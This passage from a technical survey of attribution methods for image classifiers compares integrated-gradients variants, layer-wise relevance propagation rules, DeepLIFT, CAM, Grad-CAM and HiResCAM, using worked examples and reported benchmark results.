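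Blur IG also shows the level of detail at which the evidence appears. For a steel arch bridge, most of the attribution built up while the image was still quite blurred, as the blur width fell from 6 to 3 pixels. For a Maltese dog, most of it built up as the width fell from 3 pixels to 0, which suggests that the network needed fine detail to identify the breed.

Guided IG addresses specks of noise rather than the choice of baseline. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, observed that the gradient can stay large along the straight path even where the score barely changes, so irrelevant pixels pick up attributions that don't cancel out. At each step, Guided IG therefore moves only the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest derivatives towards their final values, leaving those with large derivatives until later. The attributions are still complete,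 but the program has to calculate the steps in sequence, because each depends on the gradient at the previous one.

Kapishnikov and colleagues scored heatmaps by how well they separated the object people had marked from the rest of the image, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With an Inception network on ImageNet, Guided IG raised the score from 0.655 to 0.712. On retina photographs, it lowered the score from 0.833 to 0.619, but forcing its path to return to the straight line at 20 points raised the score to 0.863. Agreement with human markings is a doubtful measure of faithfulness, though, because on another dataset, Open Images, a plain edge detector that doesn't use the network scored 0.606, higher than ordinary IG's 0.557.

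The test function makes the effect of these choices easy to see:

| Variant | Attributions at (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| IG, white baseline | (0, 0, 0) |
| IG, average of black and white | (0.25, 0.25, 0) |
| IG, average over uniform random noise | (0.08, 0.08, 0) |
| Blur IG | (0, 0, 0) |
| Guided IG, black baseline | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

Every row is complete for its own baseline. A random image scores 5/6 on average, which leaves only 1/6 to divide between pixels 1 and 2. Blur IG gives zeros because blurring a uniform image leaves it unchanged, provided the blur averages only over pixels inside the image. Guided IG moves pixel 3 first, because the derivative with respect to that pixel is zero, and then moves the other two together.

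### From pixels to regions

Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues also doubted IG's attributions to individual pixels. They constructed functions of two pixels that equal 1 at one point and take random values of at most 0.5 elsewhere. A small change to either pixel at the peak flips the prediction, so both matter equally there. Yet IG sometimes gave one pixel an attribution of zero, because its attributions depended on the random values along the path. The sum of the two attributions remained reliable.

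XRAI therefore ranks regions. It divides the image into segments of similar colour six times, at different scales, and adds up the IG attributions from the black and white baselines inside each segment. It then adds the segment with the highest attribution per unit of area to a mask, repeating this until the mask covers the whole image. The heatmap ranks the segments by the order in which they entered the mask.

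On ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, Kapishnikov and colleagues measured a separation score of 0.836 for XRAI and 0.729 for the pixel attributions it started from. Some of this gain probably comes from the segmentation, which follows visible edges whether or not the network used them. But XRAI also scored higher, 0.720 against 0.601 on an Inception network, when they sharpened the highest-ranked parts of a blurred photograph and measured how quickly the class probability recovered.

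### A shift that changes only the heatmap

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether a heatmap can change when the classifier's behaviour does not. They trained a network with three fully connected layers on handwritten digits, with pixels running from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel. To cancel out the shift m, they changed the constant b that each first-layer unit adds to its weighted sum:

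b₂ = b₁ − w·m

After this correction, the two networks had the same activations, predictions and gradients for every digit, and both were 98.3% accurate. Gradient maps and guided backpropagation maps were identical for both networks, but gradient times input and IG with a baseline of zeros produced different maps. When Kindermans and colleagues set the baseline to the darkest pixel value in the data, the IG maps matched.

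This is because zero means black in the first network and white in the second. The same happens with the test function. Subtracting 1 makes the image equal to the zero baseline, (0, 0, 0), so all the attributions become zero. Moving the baseline to (−1, −1, −1) restores the attributions to (0.5, 0.5, 0).

Kindermans and colleagues also made the darkest-pixel baseline fail, by adding a checkered pattern to every image instead of a constant. The pattern then appeared in the heatmap. IG would have given the same map as before if they had also added the pattern to the baseline, since x − x′ would not have changed. It is risky to choose a baseline by its numerical value without checking what it looks like. Many ImageNet classifiers first subtract the average colour from each photograph, so a baseline of zeros is a greyish image rather than a black one.

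### Reveal-IG

Wang and colleagues concluded in their 2024 review that noise remained a problem for these methods. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) traces some of this noise to the early part of the path. In their measurements, IG, Guided IG and Blur IG all accumulated most of their attribution there, while the input was still far from the photograph.

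Reveal-IG replaces each image on the path with a distribution of noisy images, in which every colour value of every pixel is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. At the start, μ is 0 and σ is 1, which roughly matches the spread of normalised ImageNet photographs. At the end, μ is the value in the photograph and σ is 0.25. Reveal-IG attributes the change in the average score over the distribution, using 50 steps with 10 noisy images at each. The early distributions are so broad that unusual behaviour of the network at any one point has little influence.

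Murphy and Shrestha compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class. The results below are for a ResNet-50, and higher is better in every column. The first two columns measure how strongly the class score responds to restoring the top-ranked pixels in a blurred image or blurring them in the original. The first ranks pixels by the size of their attribution, and the second only by positive attribution. The third gives the share of positive attribution that falls on the object. The last, Sensitivity-n, compares the total attribution of a random set of pixels with the change in score from removing them. Integrated Decision Gradients, another variant of IG, gives extra weight to the part of the path where the score changes fastest.

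| Method | By size | Positive only | On the object | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.518 | 0.020 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.085 | 0.086 | 0.505 | 0.014 |
| Guided IG | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.579 | 0.036 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 0.177 | 0.100 | 0.614 | 0.021 |
| Blur IG | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.566 | 0.003 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.596 | 0.080 |

Reveal-IG's clearest advantage is in distinguishing evidence for a class from evidence against it. On a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, it came first on all four measures, scoring 0.495 on positive evidence, while Blur IG came second with 0.269. Even the best sensitivity-n score, 0.080, is very low, since the measure is usually a correlation where 1 is a perfect match. Reveal-IG takes about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 0.165 for IG. Its attributions add up to the change in the average score over the clouds,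 not exactly to the score of the photograph itself.

### An impossibility theorem

A complete heatmap divides the difference between two scores, but people often want to know other things, such as what would happen if they changed part of the image. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024) that complete attributions can be useless for such questions.

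The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one per pixel, each pixel's attribution depends only on its own function. IG qualifies, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. A user sees the attributions for an image and has to decide between two descriptions of how the score behaves when one pixel changes by up to δ and the others stay fixed. Specificity is the chance of a correct answer when the first description is true, and sensitivity (in the statistical sense, unrelated to the axiom) is the chance when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all networks that fit the description. The theorem states that

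specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. The theorem requires the baseline to lie at least partly outside the range under study. It also requires the class of models to include certain piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks of moderate size can represent.

A single pixel is enough to see why. Suppose its value is 0.5 and the baseline is 0. With one input, completeness forces the attribution to equal f(0.5) − f(0), which is 0.5 for all three of these functions:

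- f(x) = x, where brightening the pixel raises the score
- f(x) = min(3x, 1 − x), where brightening it lowers the score
- f(x) = min(2x, 0.5), where a small change has no effect

The attribution depends on the two ends of the path, so the function's behaviour near the image can change without affecting the attribution, as long as changes elsewhere on the path offset it. This remains true with a different baseline or a curved path. For example, if the score is a sum of one-pixel functions, every path gives each pixel the difference between its function's values at the image and at the baseline.

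Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to three questions:

- Local behaviour: does the score respond to very small changes in a feature?
- Recourse: would increasing or decreasing a feature raise the score on average?
- Spurious features: does the score depend at all on something it should ignore within a given range, such as a watermark on an X-ray?

The plain gradient is always right on the first question if the changes are small enough. On the test function, it correctly assigns zero to pixels 1 and 2, while IG gives each of them half the credit. The theorem doesn't contradict completeness, so IG's attributions still account for the difference from the baseline. The theorem also doesn't apply to linear models, where IG recovers the weights.

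The theorem concerns the worst case, so trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with ten networks for each of several data sets, including three of small images: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. IG and SHAP came close to guessing on recourse and spurious features in almost every experiment. The gradient and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images they were also close to guessing. The image experiments tested single pixels, which seldom affect a classifier's output much, so they don't show how well heatmaps identify important regions. The theorem, however, extends to groups of pixels.

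Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model many times on altered inputs. To find out whether a score depends on one feature, a program can try n random values of it and look for a change larger than ε. It never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real dependence with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where L is the fastest rate at which the score can change. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, then 22 runs are enough for a 90% chance. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this exhaustive search is impractical for large regions.

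## Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs neither a baseline nor a path. It starts from the class score and shares it out backwards, one layer at a time, until every pixel holds a portion. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, called each portion a relevance and required the total to stay the same at every layer:

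class score = sum of relevances in the last hidden layer = … = sum of relevances of the pixels

The conservation property of layer-wise relevance propagation resembles the completeness of Integrated Gradients, except that the pixels' relevances sum to the whole score instead of to the difference between that score and a baseline's score.

Conservation alone doesn't make a heatmap sensible. If the score is a weighted sum, a program could divide it in proportion to the absolute size of each pixel's term. The relevances would add up correctly, but they would all have the same sign as the score, so the heatmap could never mark evidence against the class. Bach and colleagues therefore keep the signs. On the forward pass, a neuron i with activation a_i contributes a_i·w_ij to neuron j. These contributions and a constant b_j, the bias, add up to the neuron's total, z_j. On the way back, neuron j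 returns its relevance in the same proportions:

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / z_j) · R_j

To explain "dog", the program sets the relevance of the "dog" output to its score and that of every other output to zero. Max-pooling steps pass relevance back along the same route as the gradient. The bias absorbs a fraction b_j/z_j of the relevance, so conservation is only approximate in practice. One heatmap takes about as long as a backward pass, and Samek, Arras and colleagues give a speed of hundreds of heatmaps per second on a graphics card in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*.

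### Rules for sharing out relevance

For example, suppose a neuron with no bias receives activations of 1 and 2 through weights of 3 and −1. The inputs contribute 3 and −2, so the total is 1. If the neuron's relevance is also 1, the basic rule assigns 3 to the first input and −2 to the second. Both shares are larger in magnitude than the original relevance, even though they still sum to 1. The shares grow as the contributions come closer to cancelling. With a second weight of −1.49, the total is 0.02, and a relevance of 1 splits into 150 and −149.

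The epsilon rule limits this by adding a small constant to the size of the denominator:

R_i = Σ_j a_i w_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) · R_j

The positive-only rule ignores negative contributions altogether. With (v)⁺ = max(v, 0), it is

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij)⁺ / Σ_h (a_h w_hj)⁺ · R_j

The gamma rule, from Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, lies in between. It keeps the negative contributions but boosts the positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ:

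R_i = Σ_j a_i (w_ij + γ(w_ij)⁺) / Σ_h a_h (w_hj + γ(w_hj)⁺) · R_j

Bach and colleagues also proposed an alpha-beta rule, which shares out the positive and negative contributions separately and lets the user weight the two. The positive-only rule is the special case with no weight on the negative side. For the neuron above, the rules give:

| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
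| Basic | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.01 | 2.97 | −1.98 | 0.99 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.25 | 2.4 | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, weights 2 and 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Positive-only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The epsilon rule absorbs some of the relevance at each neuron, and it absorbs the largest share where the neuron's total input is weak. A neuron whose inputs nearly cancel therefore passes almost no relevance to the layer below.

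### The same map as gradient times input

In a ReLU network, the basic rule produces exactly the same heatmap as gradient times input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives a short proof. Suppose that each neuron j in some layer has a relevance equal to its total times its gradient, R_j = z_j · ∂S/∂z_j. The basic rule then gives the layer below

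R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / z_j) · z_j · ∂S/∂z_j = a_i Σ_j w_ij ∂S/∂z_j = a_i · ∂S/∂a_i

The z_j cancels, so the relevances in the layer below have the same form. A ReLU preserves this form because it either passes both the value and the gradient unchanged or sets both to zero. The output neuron's relevance has this form, so the pixels' relevances do too. Computing the product directly also avoids the division, so ε is not needed.

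Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved a more general version in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. With a negligible ε, epsilon-LRP is gradient times input with the derivative f′(z) replaced by the ratio f(z)/z at every nonlinear function f. The two are equal for a ReLU but very different for a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that outputs 0.5 at zero. At z = 0.01, the sigmoid's derivative is about 0.25 and the ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP gave meaningless maps for sigmoid networks, with nearly all the attribution on a few pixels.

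Plain LRP therefore has the same weaknesses as gradient times input in the networks most people use, including saturation. At (1, 1, 1), the ReLU in the test function f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) outputs 0, so the function's output comes entirely from the output neuron's bias of 1. LRP assigns all the relevance to that bias and (0, 0, 0) to the pixels.

### DeepLIFT's reference input

Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to deal with saturation. It runs the network twice, once on the image and once on a reference input such as a black image, and shares out the difference in score in proportion to the differences in contributions. In Ancona and colleagues' terms, DeepLIFT's commonest variant, the Rescale rule, replaces the derivative with the slope between the two runs. At the test function's ReLU, the input is z = −1 for the image and z̄ = 1 for the reference, and the methods use these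 factors:

| Method | Factor at the ReLU | Value | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | f′(z) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Epsilon-LRP | f(z)/z | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| DeepLIFT | (f(z) − f(z̄))/(z − z̄) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

DeepLIFT gives the same attributions here as Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. Ancona and colleagues found that it usually approximates Integrated Gradients well, particularly in simple models, because it takes one average slope at each nonlinear function instead of averaging gradients along a path. The approximation fails when a network multiplies two signals. For ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2), for example, DeepLIFT's attributions don't add up to the change in score. Like Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT also requires a choice of baseline, and a white one gives all zeros on the test function for both methods.

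### Different rules at different depths

In a deep network, the basic rule also produces noisy heatmaps, because of the same shattered gradients that make saliency maps noisy. Early users of LRP applied one rule to every layer. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) shows the results of this approach for a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat. The basic rule produced scattered specks, while the positive-only rule produced a tidy heatmap that was nearly the same for "dog" as for "cat".

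Practitioners now usually combine the rules. Samek and colleagues explain the choice by what each part of a convolutional network does:

- **Fully connected layers near the output:** the epsilon rule, which keeps the negative evidence that separates one class from another and suppresses neurons with weak or contradictory inputs.
- **Convolutional layers:** the gamma or positive-only rule. After so many nonlinear layers it is hard to isolate the good or bad effect of a single pixel, and favouring positive contributions gives relevance to groups of pixels instead.
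- **The first layer:** a special rule, because pixel values can be negative after normalisation and the gamma and positive-only rules assume that inputs are not.

A "flat" rule, which divides relevance equally among a neuron's inputs, makes the heatmap coarser. When Kohlbrenner and colleagues used it for all the convolutional layers, the heatmaps closely resembled those from class activation mapping, described in the next section.

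Kohlbrenner and colleagues were the first to measure whether the combination helps. They calculated how much of the positive relevance fell inside the box that people had drawn around the object, for 50,000 photographs from ImageNet and about 10,000 from Pascal VOC. The combined rules located objects better than the older uniform ones. Because a network may also use the background, they tested the effect of covering either the object or everything around it with the average colour. Covering the object lowered the class score more, so the boxes are a reasonable standard on average, although relevance outside a box isn't necessarily a mistake in any one photograph.

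The combination isn't always best. Samek and colleagues used the positive-only rule throughout the image-processing part of a network that answers questions about pictures of geometric shapes, because it had worked better there than a mixture in earlier tests. They suggest tuning the rules and their constants when there is an objective measure of quality. Without one, people may choose the rules that produce the heatmap they expected. Kohlbrenner and colleagues acknowledge that the standard recipe came from looking at heatmaps.

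The positive-only rule also depends on how a network is wired. For pixel values of zero or more, the test function can equally be written as

f = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

At (1, 1, 1), the two ReLUs contribute 2 and −1. The positive-only rule excludes the −1 and assigns all the relevance to the first ReLU, so the inputs receive (0.5, 0.5, 0). In the original wiring, the same rule assigns all the relevance to the bias, and the inputs receive (0, 0, 0). The basic rule gives (0, 0, 0) for both wirings because it is equivalent to gradient times input, which depends only on the function the network computes.

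### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues supplied a theory for these rules in 2017, called deep Taylor decomposition. A Taylor expansion of the whole network in one step is unreliable, because the function is too irregular and it is hard to find a good point to expand around. They therefore expand one neuron at a time. They treat the neuron's relevance as its activation times a constant c, and look for a root point, a nearby set of inputs ã at which the activation is zero. Input i then gets

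(a_i − ã_i) · w_i · c

For the neuron in the example, c is 1 and the inputs are (1, 2). Each root point of 3a₁ − a₂ = 0 yields a different division:

- The origin, (0, 0), gives 3 and −2, the basic rule.
- The point (0.5, 1.5) gives 1.5 and −0.5, the gamma rule with γ = 1.
- The point (2/3, 2) gives 1 and 0, the positive-only rule.

The origin is 2.24 away from the actual inputs, and the last point is only 0.33 away. Samek and colleagues attribute the noise of the basic rule to the origin's distance, since expanding around a remote point brings in factors that have little to do with the image. The epsilon rule corresponds to a point a little way from the origin towards the inputs. In this theory, choosing a rule amounts to choosing a root point, but the user still has to make that choice. The theory also assumes that c stays roughly constant when the neuron's inputs change, which Samek and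 colleagues support with an approximate argument.

### The signal and the distractor

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, object that LRP gives the wrong answer even for a linear model. Their example has two inputs. The first contains a signal plus a distractor, and the second contains only the distractor:

x1 = signal + distractor, x2 = distractor, y = x1 − x2

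The model recovers the signal perfectly by subtracting the second input from the first. Its weights are 1 and −1, although only the first input contains any signal. Here the weights depend mostly on the distractor. If the second input contained twice the distractor, its weight would have to be −0.5, even though the signal would be unchanged.

If the signal is 1 and the distractor 5, the inputs are 6 and 5, and LRP assigns them relevances of 6 and −5. The distractor cancels out in the forward pass but contributes to both relevances, and Kindermans and colleagues attribute the noise in LRP maps of deep networks to this. Their alternative, PatternAttribution, uses training data to estimate how each neuron's inputs vary with its output. If the distractor is independent of the signal, only the first input in the example varies with the output, so PatternAttribution assigns it 1 and the second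 input 0. In VGG-16, the directions they learned this way captured more information about each neuron's output than its weights did.

Samek and colleagues take the opposite view of linear models. They consider weight times input the right explanation because the products add up to the output and reflect what the model does with each value. The disagreement is about what the heatmap should explain. The model uses the second input, and setting it to zero would raise the output from 1 to 6, so the −5 is faithful to the model. That is useful to an engineer checking whether a classifier uses the background, but it misleads someone who wants to know where in the image the signal is, such as a doctor looking for a tumour.

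### Heatmaps that ignore the class

The second criticism is harder to answer. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) prove in *When Explanations Lie* that relevances propagated with the positive-only rule gradually lose information about which class is being explained. Each step back through a layer multiplies the relevances by a matrix of shares. This matrix depends on the image and the weights but not on the class, and under this rule it has no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which maps every starting vector to a multiple of the same vector.

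A layer with two neurons is enough to see it happen. Suppose that at each step the first neuron sends 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second sends 40% and 60%. One class starts with all its relevance on the first neuron and another with all of it on the second:

| Steps back | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
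| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

Each step shrinks the difference to 30% of what it was. After five steps the two maps would look identical.

Sixt and colleagues found the same in trained networks. On VGG-16, the positive-only heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in one photograph were almost indistinguishable. The team also sent random relevances back from the final layer on 200 ImageNet images. For nearly every modified backpropagation method they tried, including PatternAttribution, the results had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Only the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT avoided this convergence. DeepLIFT avoids it by letting positive and negative relevance influence each other, and it failed too once the team removed that interaction. They suspect few people noticed the problem because most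 test photographs contain a single object. The problem may matter little in some uses, such as brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local signs of damage are informative and there is little conflicting evidence.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) gives a different explanation with weaker assumptions, in which the backward signal comes to align with the input as it passes through the layers. This explanation also covers guided backpropagation, to which the proof about non-negative matrices doesn't apply.

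The combined rules only partly solve the problem. The epsilon rule keeps the explanations for different classes distinct in the fully connected layers, and on VGG-16 the heatmaps then change with the class. But Sixt and colleagues point out that the convolutional layers below still converge, so the class affects which areas are brighter, but not the details highlighted within them. The combination didn't solve the problem on ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, placed after a step that averages over all positions.

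Contrastive LRP changes the starting relevances instead. It subtracts the other classes, giving the target class its score S and each of the other N − 1 classes −S/(N − 1). With scores of 4 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "ball", the starting values are 4, −2 and −2. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, object that this penalises every other class equally, whether or not it appears in the picture. They start from the derivative of the target's probability with respect to each score:

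target class: P_t(1 − P_t); any other class k: −P_t·P_k

The starting values become 0.132 for "dog", −0.096 for "cat" and −0.035 for "ball", so the method removes the likelier rival more strongly. On 50,000 images with VGG-16, it outperformed both ordinary and contrastive LRP. In one photograph, it removed almost the whole spider from the heatmap for "spider web". This helps explain why the label was "web" and not "spider", but the spider could well be part of the network's evidence for a web. The method did badly when the target filled the image or was a small part of it.

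Sixt and colleagues are not persuaded by contrastive LRP, because the backward steps still converge. If two maps are nearly identical, their difference is very small, and rescaling the heatmap for display magnifies it. The heatmap now changes with the class, but it is based on the little information that remains after the backward pass.

### Transformers and other newer networks

LRP's rules assume fixed weights, but a transformer's attention step multiplies an attention matrix A by a set of values V, and both depend on the image. Layer normalisation causes a similar problem because it rescales each patch's features by their own mean and spread, and either operation can break conservation.

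*Playing the network backward* (2026) sorts the solutions for vision transformers by what they hold fixed. Conservative propagation and a 2026 method called DAVE treat A and the normalisation statistics as constants and send relevance only through V. Samek and colleagues had described the same approach for recurrent networks, where all the relevance goes to the signal and none to the gate that controls it. As a result, a patch receives no relevance for directing attention to another patch. AttnLRP, from 2024, also sends relevance through the softmax and the product that determine A. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares these rules with removing one input at a time and finds that the two can disagree, so conserving relevance doesn't guarantee that an input's score matches the effect of removing it. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) finds that the existing rules also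 leave out the relevance of positional information, which encodes where each patch or word belongs.

Writing rules for every new architecture is laborious. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, a version meant to avoid this work by running on any architecture. When a step needs an activation that isn't yet available, the program sends a placeholder ahead and fills it in later. Skip connections, which both ResNets and transformers use, can leave two branches waiting for each other, so the program passes placeholders on before all the inputs have arrived.

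Researchers have also begun to use relevance for purposes other than heatmaps. *RelP* (2025) uses LRP's coefficients to find the internal components of a language model that produce a given behaviour. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to score the relevance of each token while a model that handles both images and text is running, to reduce the model's false statements.

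## Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM) traces a classification back only to the last convolutional layer, whereas layer-wise relevance propagation continues to the pixels and its heatmaps pick up noise from the many layers it passes through. The feature maps in the last convolutional layer still form a grid that matches positions in the photograph, and their filters respond to large patterns such as parts of objects. A heatmap on this grid is coarse but usually smooth, and it changes with the class being explained.

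### CAM: the same two sums in a different order

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, derived CAM for networks that end in global average pooling. This step replaces each feature map of the last convolutional layer with its average over all positions. One fully connected layer then computes each class score as a weighted sum of the averages. Let A_ij^k be the value of feature map k at row i and column j, Z the number of positions, and w_k^c the weight that connects map k to class c. Leaving out the bias, the score is

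S_c = Σ_k w_k^c · (1/Z) Σ_ij A_ij^k

Swapping the two sums gives

S_c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ( Σ_k w_k^c A_ij^k )

The expression in brackets has one value for each position, and these values are the CAM heatmap. Their average is the class score.

For example, suppose a network has two feature maps on a 2-by-2 grid. The first responds to ears and equals [[4, 0], [0, 0]], and the second responds to wheels and equals [[0, 0], [0, 2]]. If the weights for "dog" are 1 and −1, the "dog" heatmap is [[4, 0], [0, −2]] and the "dog" score is its average, 0.5. In one of Zhou and colleagues' photographs of a building, the heatmap for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the heatmap for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

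Many networks don't end in global average pooling. To apply CAM to AlexNet and VGG, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the fully connected layers with a new convolutional layer and the pooling step, then retrain the networks. The top-1 classification error rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, though adding two more convolutional layers lowered AlexNet's error to 44.9%.

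### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by taking the weights from the gradient. Grad-CAM runs the network forward once and sends the gradient of the class score back only as far as the chosen convolutional layer. It averages the gradient over each feature map to get that map's weight:

α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A_ij^k

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

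L_c = ReLU( Σ_k α_k^c A^k )

In a network with global average pooling, every position in map k has the same derivative, w_k^c/Z, so the average is also w_k^c/Z. Grad-CAM therefore gives the CAM heatmap divided by Z, with negative values set to zero. In the example above, the weights are 0.25 and −0.25 and the heatmap is [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. Software normally rescales a heatmap to the range 0 to 1 before displaying it, so dividing by Z makes no visible difference. Grad-CAM and CAM are related in this way at the last convolutional layer of ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, which all end in global average pooling.

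The final ReLU removes negative values, which tend to fall on other objects, such as a cat when the class is "dog". When Selvaraju and colleagues left it out, their error rate for drawing boxes around objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. They also reversed the sign of the gradients to highlight regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class.

Rescaling a heatmap hides how strong the evidence is. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the correct breed of dog, fell to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the Grad-CAM heatmap for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They count this as robustness, but a user who saw only that heatmap could not tell that the network gave "boxer" almost no probability.

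Grad-CAM works with any output that has a gradient, not just a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network that answers questions about photographs and asked for the colour of a fire hydrant with a yellow cap. The heatmap for the answer "red" covered the lower part of the hydrant, and the heatmap for "yellow" covered the cap.

### The coarse grid and Guided Grad-CAM

The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has a grid of 14 by 14 positions, so each value in its Grad-CAM heatmap covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. The smooth blobs in published Grad-CAM pictures come from interpolating between these 196 values. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the heatmaps missed thin objects such as bicycles, probably because the grid is so coarse. Earlier layers have finer grids but respond to local details such as edges, and the team found that heatmaps from progressively earlier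 layers were worse at locating objects.

Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by enlarging the heatmap to the size of the image and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. For "tiger cat", the result shows the stripes on the cat and leaves out the dog beside it. But guided backpropagation largely reproduces the photograph whatever the class, so the class mainly affects which area Guided Grad-CAM shows. The stripes may appear because they are in the photograph, whether or not the network used them.

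### The original results

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on ImageNet's localisation task, in which an answer is correct only if both the label and the bounding box are right. They kept the parts of each heatmap above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece.

| Method on VGG-16 | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error |
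|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |
| CAM, retrained network | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |

Grad-CAM's small lead over CAM in the first column comes from its more accurate classifier. Among the photographs with a correct top-1 label, the box was right for 64.3% with CAM, 62.5% with Grad-CAM and 55.8% with plain gradients. Grad-CAM's advantage is that its boxes are nearly as accurate as CAM's without any change to the network.

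Selvaraju and colleagues also compared heatmaps with occlusion maps, which record how much the score falls when a patch of the image is covered. Over 2,510 photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection, the average rank correlation with occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the earlier methods. A correlation of 0.254 is still weak, so Grad-CAM and occlusion maps often rank the importance of image regions differently.

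### When averaging goes wrong

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map, which is harmless if the gradient is the same at every position. In VGG-16 the gradient can vary by position, because the feature maps feed into fully connected layers. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) shows that Grad-CAM can highlight places that such networks didn't use.

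Take a single feature map and its gradient:

A = [[4, 0], [0, 0]], ∂S_c/∂A = [[0, 2], [0, 0]]

The average gradient is (0 + 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives [[2, 0], [0, 0]]. It marks the top-left cell, although the score's gradient there is zero. The only nonzero gradient is in the top-right cell, where the feature map is zero.

HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin's alternative, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and never averages over positions:

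H_c = Σ_k (∂S_c/∂A^k) ⊙ A^k

where ⊙ means multiplying cell by cell. In the example, 4 × 0 and 0 × 2 are both zero, so the whole heatmap is blank.

The three-pixel test function shows the same problem if its pixels are treated as a feature map with three positions. For the faint image (0.3, 0.3, 1), the gradient is (1, 1, 0) and its average is 2/3. Grad-CAM gives (0.2, 0.2, 0.67), so its heatmap is brightest at the pixel that has no effect on the function's output. HiResCAM gives (0.3, 0.3, 0), the same as gradient times input. At (1, 1, 1) the gradient is zero and both heatmaps are blank, so HiResCAM doesn't solve saturation.

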